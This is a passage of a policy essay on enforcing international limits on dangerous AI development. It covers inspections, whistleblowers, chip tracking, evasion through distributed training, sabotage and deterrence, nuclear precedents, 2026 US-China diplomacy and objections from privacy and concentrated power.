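Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help enforce limits on research. Eight target covert projects, twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, and five apply to known chips. The other three would stop capable models, algorithms and data from spreading. He considers three kinds of violator: a secret state programme, a well-known AI company, and academics or others with few resources. A mechanism that works on one may be useless against another. An auditor working at OpenAI, for example, would learn nothing about a secret military laboratory.

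Scher favours software that reads declared companies' code and reports only possible violations, so inspectors would see fewer trade secrets. Inspectors would still have to confirm that each company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the software. Another option is permanent human auditors, like the inspectors regulators have stationed at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

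Scher thinks the best ways to detect covert projects are whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, such as tracing payments and interviewing researchers. Governments could offer whistleblowers rewards, anonymity and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher also lists lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they work for screening.

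Whistleblowers are much more likely to expose a large secret project than a small one. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that somebody reports it that year is about 87 per cent with 100 people, 18 per cent with ten and 6 per cent with three. A dictatorship could make its staff less likely to talk, for instance by threatening their families.

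Inspectors could also catch a secret discovery when its inventors try to use it. A group that found a better training method might need a large monitored cluster to get the full benefit, and inspectors there could look for unfamiliar methods. This would work well against anyone trying to train a frontier model, but hardly at all against anyone training a small one.

The law would deter many people even before any inspections. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut total effort to 1–10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. He warns that enforcement would become harder if AI models learn to do most of the research, because a secret project would then need few experts who might reveal it.

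The table summarises the main tools.

| Tool | Works best on | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Sites above about 10 MW | Available now, without the other country's consent |
| Power records | Sites above about 10 MW | Available where electricity companies cooperate |
| Chip accounting | Newly made chips | Feasible, but needs the cooperation of manufacturers and buyers |
| Inspectors on site | Declared data centres and companies | Available once a country lets them in |
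| Checks on chip use | Declared chips | Mostly still in research |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Projects with many staff | Available now, with unpredictable results |

### Copied models on private computers

None of these tools would reliably find a copied model, because someone could use it alone, without a large computing cluster or any contact with the developer. Finding every copy would require searching private computers, which no inspection agency could do and few people would accept.

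One of Scher's 28 mechanisms would make chips run only approved models. The closest precedent is the software that film and music companies use to block unauthorised copies, which he admits has a poor record. The mechanism also couldn't help with chips people already own.

Governments would therefore have to act earlier, by preventing the model's release or theft, or later, when its user tries to obtain something physical. If an attack is entirely digital, investigators might see nothing until it begins.

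### Training spread over many sites

Distributed training divides one training run among separate sites that exchange results over a network. New methods need far less communication between sites than ordinary training does, so the sites no longer have to be close together or have special connections. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute the computers, and warn that both could make it easier for developers to stay below regulatory limits.

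*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) simulates a well-funded developer who keeps every site below the 16-H100 limit in MIRI's draft agreement. Rahman works at MIRI, and the institute's proposal did badly in his simulation. He estimates that a developer with $1.6 million of hardware could reach 10^24 FLOP, where the draft's ban begins, within two years. Reaching 10^25 FLOP, where a stricter set of EU rules begins, would take $31 million, and reaching California's threshold of 10^26 would take $3.8 billion.

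Distributed training is less efficient at larger scales. In the simulation, a distributed run of 10^26 FLOP produced a model only about as good as an efficient run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would in a single data centre. The 10^24 FLOP run lost almost no efficiency. Low thresholds are therefore the easiest to evade by distributing training, which is a problem for any threshold that has to fall over time.

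The largest published run that used these methods took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so Rahman's estimate for 10^24 is a modest extrapolation. His figures for 10^26 are much less certain. He also assumes that the developer has plenty of good data and can keep the run going undetected for up to two years.

Researchers outside MIRI have reached a compatible result for much larger sites. Rahman reports that Sevilla and Troynikov (2025) judged it technically feasible to link 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. The sites would use 10 gigawatts in total, an average of over 400 megawatts each, and each would be obvious in satellite images. The estimate therefore supports the claim that distributed training can work at scale, but not that it could be hidden.

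Rahman expects limits on internet speed and monitoring of internet traffic to achieve little. He prefers chip tracking, whistleblower programmes, and limits on both the memory and the speed of unregistered clusters. Chip tracking is especially useful because distributed training wastes some computing power, so a violator has to obtain more chips. Using more sites also raises the chance of discovery. If each site had a 1 per cent chance of discovery every month (an invented figure), an operation with two sites would have about a 62 per cent chance of going undetected for two years, while one with 40 sites would have a chance of less than one in 10,000.

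### Inspections that reveal too much

Governments may refuse inspections even when they are technically possible. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who contributed to the Perry World House collection, think two features of a technology largely determine whether arms control can work: how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and businesses use it.

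Arms control is hardest when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Governments then need intrusive inspections to detect cheating, and those inspections expose other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" and put AI in it. Nuclear technology is outside it. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but the technology has few uses, so inspectors who visit a reactor learn little about a country's tanks or its car industry. Ships are outside it too, because although they have many uses, foreign spies can usually recognise a battleship without going aboard.

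Anti-satellite weapons show how this can block an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit them in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one, and the Soviets feared that the American Space Shuttle might do so. Inspections could have helped, but American officials thought they would reveal too much about other military systems. All three rounds failed, even though the two countries reached agreements on nuclear missiles in the same period.

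Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an "IAEA for AI" would not work, because inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. Their argument is strong against a ban on military AI but weaker against a limit on computing, because if a rule bans all training above a certain size, inspectors don't have to decide whether a model is for military or civilian use. They would still see sensitive information inside a data centre, so software that reports only violations could be very valuable.

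One proposal is to make military AI easier to recognise, for example by giving it separate hardware or a technical marker. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent when they came to keep their long-range missiles in underground silos and their space rockets on open launch pads, which made the two easy to tell apart. Similar differences could help detect violations of future limits on AI-guided weapons, but they would do little about a terrorist who uses an ordinary civilian model.

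### The right to challenge

Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are meant to balance intrusive inspection with secrecy. A member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. It may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site, and they can watch the exits in the meantime. Once they are inside, the government can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms they enter. The treaty organisation's Executive Council can stop a frivolous request, but only by a three-quarters vote.

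No member has ever used this right, not even against Syria. A government that demands an inspection is publicly accusing another of cheating, and it may have to reveal how it knows. If the inspectors find nothing, the accusation will embarrass the government that made it and make the accused look innocent. The accused may also demand an inspection in return. The right could still deter some cheating, but the fear of an inspection probably fades the longer none takes place.

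An AI agreement could give each side a yearly quota of inspections that it could use without alleging a violation. The New START treaty, for example, let the United States and Russia each make up to 18 such inspections a year. As another safeguard, Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve search warrants.

The chemical convention's timetable would also be too slow for some AI violations. The 12 hours' notice and the 108 hours of waiting add up to five days, and a cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in three days. Guards at the gate might stop a lorry full of chemicals, but they couldn't stop the developer from sending a finished model abroad over the internet. Inspectors who arrived late might still find the chips from a cluster that large, because moving more than a thousand heavy servers takes time, but a cluster of 16 H100s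 could fit in a van.

### Sanctions, sabotage and force

The response to a violation that inspectors find depends on who committed it. A government can prosecute a company or research group on its own territory and seize its chips. If the government refuses, or is itself the violator, other countries have to put pressure on it. The MIRI draft starts with ordinary measures such as sanctions and visa bans. If these fail, members could disrupt the forbidden project through sabotage or, at the extreme, military attack.

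Sanctions work slowly. The UN Security Council first imposed them on North Korea in 2006 over its nuclear testing, and the country has since built dozens of warheads. Refusing to sell a violator chips would have a more direct effect on an AI project, but it would not remove the chips the violator already had. A ban on chip sales would also matter less each year if training kept getting cheaper.

Sabotage can be faster, but it must also happen before the training run ends, because destroying a data centre afterwards does not destroy copies of the model elsewhere. An attacker would need to discover the project, decide that it was dangerous and act within weeks or even days. This short deadline favours planning attacks in advance, but such plans also raise the risk of attacking by mistake.

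### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, relies on the threat of sabotage to restrain the great powers. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing mutual assured destruction, the Cold War name for mutual nuclear vulnerability. Under MAIM, any state that bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it would have little reason to try. The sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in roughly this position.

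The threat of sabotage works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project in time and cripple it. Both sides also need a similar idea of what counts as a bid for dominance, or one may attack a project that the other considers normal. The project's owner must believe that its rivals would act, but also that they would leave it alone if it held back. The sabotage must not start a war worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest keeping data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

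Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House collection, raises doubts about preventive attacks on AI in general that also apply to MAIM. Small covert attacks are the easiest to carry out without starting a war, but they may not do enough damage. Large attacks could, but they would be easy to attribute, and the victim might retaliate. The threat of retaliation against its own AI industry may not deter a state that is losing the race, because it would be giving up a weaker industry to cripple a stronger one. Mueller also notes that deliberately making American AI vulnerable would be hard, because the industry is large, has a lot of spare capacity and belongs mostly to private companies.

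Distributed training would make the industry even harder to cripple. If a training run were split equally across 23 sites and its software could tolerate the loss of one, destroying a data centre would remove only about 4 per cent of the run's computing power.

Defining dominance may be the hardest part. Nuclear powers know what a missile launch looks like, but there is no agreed sign that a company has started to train a decisive AI model. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so exaggerated claims by AI companies could provoke an attack on a project that was never close to success. But if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI, a country that falls behind still has some protection and less reason to strike.

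Two governments with large, visible projects and direct lines of communication might be able to manage these problems, but MAIM is of very little use against small groups. A cult or criminal gang has no huge data centre to threaten. The police can usually arrest its members if investigators know where they are, and nobody can sabotage a group that hasn't been found. A cyberattack on one computer also can't remove a model that thousands of people have already copied.

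### Osirak and Stuxnet

Two attacks on nuclear programmes offer some evidence about whether sabotage delays a project or encourages it. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The attack deprived Iraq of the reactor, which France never replaced.

But Iraq then began a much larger secret effort to enrich uranium, which employed thousands of people by the 1991 Gulf War. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the attack pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also turned a hesitant programme into a determined one. Saddam Hussein might have sought the bomb anyway, so nobody can be sure how much of that determination came from the attack. Only the war and the inspections that followed it stopped the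 programme.

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, in about 2009 and 2010. Researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them, and by late 2013 it had installed about 19,000. Estimates of how long the worm delayed Iran range from almost no time to about two years. It also spread to computers far outside Iran, so security researchers, and presumably other governments, could study it.

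Stuxnet did not obviously make Iran more determined, perhaps because it was secret at first and killed nobody. The attack shows that a cyberattack can slow a programme without starting a war, but the delay was short, and Iran's centrifuges were an old and unreliable design. Syria is stronger evidence that attacks can work, since it apparently never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Syria had relied on North Korean help and may have had no practical way to start again.

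The evidence suggests that an attack can delay a programme by a year or more, and by much longer if the target can't easily replace what it has lost. AI chips are replaceable as long as somebody will sell them, and a state that loses some may need fewer by the time it rebuilds. Iraq's move into secrecy is a more worrying precedent. Osirak was a declared reactor under international inspection, but the programme that followed the attack on it was hidden. Iran also suspended its cooperation with the IAEA within weeks of the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025. A government that lost a large data centre to an air strike would have good reason to replace it with many small ones that satellites can't reliably identify.

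## Why would states join, and who would hold the power?

Sanctions and sabotage may hold back one or two determined governments but would not work against dozens at once, so a nonproliferation regime needs most governments to join willingly and stay in. The decisions of the United States and China matter most, because their companies do most of the world's frontier AI development.

### What the United States and China have in common

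Neither the United States nor China would gain if a cult or a criminal gang could make a weapon of mass destruction, and neither can prevent it alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped frontier development by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

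The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries and acted on it despite their rivalry. The United States and China still share that interest to some extent. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also discussed limiting the spread of nuclear weapons when they met again in November, according to remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported in Minval Politika's *Трамп и Си обсудили ограничения на применение искусственного интеллекта в военных целях*.

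A toy calculation illustrates when a shared interest is enough for states to cooperate. Suppose a mass-casualty attack would cost each of two countries $5 trillion, and restricting its own AI companies would cost each $50 billion a year. The chance of an attack is 2 per cent a year if neither restricts them, 1.8 per cent if only one does (because attackers can use the other's models) and 0.5 per cent if both do. A country that acts alone pays $50 billion to avoid an expected loss of $10 billion, so it won't. But if the other country already has restrictions, adding its own avoids an expected loss of $65 billion, which is more than they cost. On these numbers, each government should restrict its companies if it is at least 73 per cent sure that the other will too. Inspections are valuable partly because they raise that confidence.

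If the restrictions cost $70 billion a year instead, each country would do better by cheating, even if it were sure the other would comply. Both would still be slightly better off if both complied than if neither did. Trust would not be enough to make them comply, but a penalty of more than $5 billion a year for cheating would be.

### Why they might still refuse

Many American officials think restrictions would be very damaging, because they see AI as a race. After the November meeting, Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins", using the administration's new name for AI, "super intelligence" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Bessent argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American companies to stay ahead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is a decent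 argument against a halt, but not against limits on release, since a company can stay ahead while keeping its best models private.

Some influential Chinese experts also oppose slowing down. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* quotes Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, as saying "Development is paramount". He would accept limits on systems that could exceed their design or rewrite their own goals. Those limits address loss of control, so an agreement on weapons would need a separate justification.

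Open-weight models are probably harder to agree on. Publishing weights lets Chinese companies win users abroad without having enough chips to serve them all. A general ban on publishing weights would hurt China more than the United States, and Beijing could reasonably suspect that Washington wanted it for commercial reasons. A rule that covered only models able to help with weapons, and applied the same test to both countries, would be easier to defend.

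Neither country is likely to let foreign inspectors into its military AI programmes. A regime could exempt those programmes, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in effect exempted five nuclear arsenals, and still keep weapons from private groups. But each country would then worry that the other was moving forbidden commercial work into military laboratories. Military models can also be stolen, so an exemption would need to include security rules.

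### Other AI producers, and countries with little AI industry

The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have real influence, because AI companies depend on their chipmaking machines, memory chips and materials. The three countries would also lose sales.

Taiwan is a more awkward case because its factories make most of the advanced chips, but China claims the island and it has no seat at the United Nations. The nuclear regime still covers Taiwan, even though Taiwan lost its membership of the IAEA in the 1970s. The agency's inspectors visit its reactors under an arrangement that involves the United States.

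Countries such as France, India and the United Arab Emirates have paid for their own AI partly to avoid depending on American or Chinese companies. Joining a regime led by the United States and China would mean accepting that dependence, perhaps for decades.

Most countries have little AI industry, so they would give up few plans by joining. They have a lot to gain, because a pandemic that started elsewhere would reach them, and many have weak hospitals and get vaccines late. But they would lose access to new open-weight models, which their universities and companies can use without a foreign supplier's permission. Their membership also matters more than their share of AI chips suggests, because a violator looks for the place with the fewest checks. Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear network, for example, had centrifuge parts made in Malaysia and shipped through Dubai.

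### What a regime could offer

Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions on countries that still refuse to join.

Access to safe AI services would attract members only if they could rely on it. The IAEA keeps a reserve of uranium fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply fails for political reasons. When officials proposed such reserves, several developing countries suspected that the offer would become an excuse to deny them their own enrichment plants. They would have at least as much reason to worry about AI, because the United States cut off Mythos, a leading model, worldwide at short notice in June 2026. Hosting the service in several countries, with published rules about when anyone could lose access, would make the promise of access more believable.

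The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is the most encouraging precedent for combining shared benefits with trade penalties. Its members penalised countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them in the controlled chemicals. In 1990 members also agreed to a fund to cover developing countries' compliance costs, and China and India joined soon afterwards. Every UN member now belongs. An agreement on AI would be harder to reach, though, because industry soon had substitutes for most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and no government thought those chemicals would determine which country dominated the world.

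Security guarantees have a worse record. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a much larger invasion in 2022. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his weapons programmes in 2003, and rebels with NATO air support overthrew him in 2011. Practical help with defence, such as outbreak detectors, software repairs and a guaranteed share of vaccines, would be a better offer, because members would receive much of it before they had to trust anyone.

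### Resentment of unequal rights

Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister in 1998, called the NPT's division between five nuclear-weapon states and everyone else "nuclear apartheid". The treaty was due to last 25 years, which gave members without nuclear weapons some leverage. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for promises on disarmament and the Middle East that remain largely unfulfilled. In a 2017 vote, 122 governments backed a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

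Resentment has made the NPT regime harder to improve. Brazil, for example, refuses to accept the IAEA's stronger inspections and points to the lack of disarmament. But resentment has not driven countries out of the treaty, as North Korea is the only one to have announced its withdrawal.

An unequal AI regime might cause more resentment than the NPT does, because a monopoly on the best AI would bring commercial as well as military advantages. How unequal it would be depends on the design. The plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* resembles the NPT, since the great powers would keep developing AI while denying dangerous uses to others. The MIRI draft's training limits would bind the United States and China too, so the main inequality would be in who makes the decisions.

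### Who would make the decisions

The draft gives control to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council could add other states that are powerful or have particular leverage over AI development. A technical body would coordinate restrictions and inspections. Scher and colleagues want few members because a small council can change the rules quickly. They also expect the United States and China to dominate any agreement, regardless of its formal rules.

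A council of two could act quickly, which is an advantage given how long larger bodies have taken to update their lists. But if both members had to agree, either could block action against its own companies. If they did agree, nobody else could stop them, and other governments would be obeying rules they had no part in making.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a more inclusive arrangement in 2023. An International AI Organization would certify countries that regulate their AI developers properly, much as international civil aviation bodies audit national regulators. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. The same standard would apply to every country, and the organisation would inspect national regulators rather than every company. The proposal's weakness is that few countries could afford to stop trading with the United States or China if either failed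 certification.

The committee that runs the Montreal Protocol's fund has seven members from developing countries and seven from richer ones. If they cannot agree, a decision needs a majority of each group as well as two-thirds overall. An AI regime could let a small council impose temporary emergency controls but require a similar double majority to make them permanent. The United States and China would have less power than under the MIRI draft, but they might accept that if it persuaded enough other countries to enforce the rules.

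### What governments and companies have agreed so far

Existing diplomacy is much more modest. China's commerce ministry said China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the summit that followed, they agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports. The agreement commits them to exchange views on risks and benefits, but not to restrict any model. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

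Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* said the next round would be on 27 November. But in December The Free Press Journal said that the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the November summit in Shenzhen.

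Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. According to Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry spoke only of keeping AI under human control and mentioned no specific military limits. Even a firm agreement would cover only how the two armies use AI and would not limit who else can get it.

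Trump's position has varied. Before the September summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. After Shenzhen he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He also opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which seems to rule out an international agency but might leave room for two governments to adopt similar national rules.

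In the United States, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

Some developers have asked for more. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for American legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises the five:

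- Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or approved auditors would test models, and officials could block those that posed unacceptable risks.
- Independent evaluators would get nearly the same access as employees.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next generation.
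- Safety and security standards would rise with a model's abilities, and officials could stop training or deployment if a developer fell short.

The principle on standards is the most relevant to nonproliferation because it could require good protection for model weights. None of the five principles is binding yet. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, and is testing a 14-day version of the waiting period. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), but Trump could veto a bill.

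The United Nations has more members but less power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel publishes assessments but cannot regulate anyone, and it does not cover military AI. Xi wants the UN to take a leading role in regulating AI, but the only binding UN rule close to the subject is still Resolution 1540, which predates modern AI.

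In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggests that the United States and China next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would be a sensible step towards nonproliferation, because shared tests could lead to shared limits on release. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese research institute on AI strategy, makes the more immediate suggestion that the two countries agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

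### The objection that such powers cost too much

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against what they call extraordinary government intervention. They mean policies that act before any harm has occurred, restrict people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypass normal democratic procedures. They think a policy needs stronger justification the more of these features it has.

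Kapoor and Narayanan point out that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Its basic techniques are well known, and rivals can match the best models within months. To keep a capability from everyone, a government would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps control where researchers travel. The government's powers would keep growing, because AI will not be the last digital technology with dangerous uses. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance where they would stop. They also consider the approach brittle, because one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it and leave society with weak defences.

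This is a very strong argument against relying on nonproliferation while defences still work. It is weaker if hardening has already failed, because the alternative they favour is more hardening. They also think limits on access may help in the short run, and they support screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. So for biological weapons, much of the disagreement is about controlling AI models, not about whether to have any controls.

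Supporters can answer the challenge about limits by writing them into the treaty. It could cover only weapons able to kill on a very large scale, list the powers that officials may use, and require national parliaments to vote again before officials gain any more. Leaving an offence-dominant weapon uncontrolled would also be dangerous, and the risk would add up over time. If the weapon created a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the chance over fifty years would be about 39 per cent.

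### The objections from privacy and openness

Temporary surveillance powers tend to last and spread. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress made it easier for investigators to get business records in terrorism cases. The power had an expiry date, and a secret court supervised its use. In 2013 the public learned that the National Security Agency was using it to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. Congress had renewed the power several times by then, and did not end the bulk collection until 2015. Expiry dates and secret courts are evidently not enough to limit a power if the public does not know how officials use it.

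A regime could avoid much of this danger by inspecting chip factories, data centres and DNA suppliers instead of ordinary people. It could publish how many searches its inspectors made and what they found, and let people challenge the searches in open court. This approach largely fails for a cyber weapon that needs no scarce ingredient, so governments would have to choose between much more intrusive monitoring and living with some attacks.

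Limits on open-weight models would also do harm, because the models benefit millions of people, almost none of whom want a weapon. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patients' records abroad. Researchers can study its inner workings, and a small company can adapt it without fearing that the supplier will raise prices or withdraw it.

Narrow rules would preserve most of the benefits at first. Developers could still publish any model that did not help with a covered weapon when testers removed its safeguards. They might also be able to publish stronger models if they could leave out the dangerous knowledge without weakening the models much in other areas. But as general models improve, more of them will understand enough science to fail the test, and after some years the same rule could cover most of the models that people want to publish.

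### The objection from concentrated power

A regime that prevented others from catching up could leave the best AI with two governments and a few companies. They could use it to win elections, watch opponents or dominate other countries, and anyone who tried to build a rival system would be breaking the law. Companies might also shape the rules to keep out competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, arguing that Amodei's proposals would give officials a kill switch over AI without saying who would control the officials. He also thinks rules aimed only at frontier companies would let those companies write the rules.

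Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some routes to authoritarian rule, although they think the present race creates more. They have a point, because their training limits would stop the leaders in that race as well as the followers. A regime that restrained only weak states and private groups would not slow the leaders, so it would carry a greater risk of concentrated power. But the training limits would help only if inspectors could tell whether the leaders were obeying them.

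Dividing authority would further reduce the risk of abuse. One body could test models, another could decide on restrictions, and national courts could review how officials enforced them. Evaluators from several countries could work inside the leading companies and be protected from dismissal if they reported a violation. No company should help choose the limits for its competitors. None of these measures would stop a government that already controlled the strongest models and was willing to ignore the courts.

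### How the restrictions could end

Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely. A regime aimed at weapons could use a condition that is easier to measure. Governments could loosen each control once the tests that justified it gave reassuring results.

| Control | Evidence that would justify loosening it | How to loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on models that help with hacking | AI-equipped defenders keep winning repeated exercises, and operators have repaired most critical systems | Widen access to models on company servers, then allow open release |
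| Limits on models that help with biological weapons | Masks, clean air, detection and treatments contain simulated outbreaks of unfamiliar diseases | Admit more laboratories, then the public, then allow open release |
| Training limits and chip registration | Models above the limit prove safe, or dangerous models no longer need much compute | Raise the limit in the first case, abolish it in the second |
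| Screening of DNA orders and precursor chemicals | Attackers no longer need the screened inputs, or defences work well without screening | Exempt the safest products and customers first |

Open release should come last because nobody can reverse it. If wider access on company servers led to more attacks, developers could restrict it again. Controls that have stopped working should end too, even if the danger remains. The American limits on computer exports lasted for years after ordinary machines had made them useless.

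Expiry dates would force governments to review the evidence, but they can also end a control that people still need. A restriction that needed renewal every two years, with a 90 per cent chance of passing each time, would have only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving twenty years. The American programme to secure high-risk chemical sites lapsed in this way in 2023. It would be better to reserve automatic expiry for the powers most open to abuse, such as surveillance and bans on publication, and let cheap, less intrusive controls continue until members voted to end them.

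The treaty would also need rules for members who wanted to leave. The NPT requires only three months' notice, and a country with a few thousand advanced chips could train a dangerous model in much less time. A year's notice would be safer, with inspections continuing throughout. The treaty could also require a departing member to return any chips it had bought through the regime or keep them under inspection. These rules might constrain a small country, but nobody could easily enforce them against the United States or China, and if either left, the other would probably follow.
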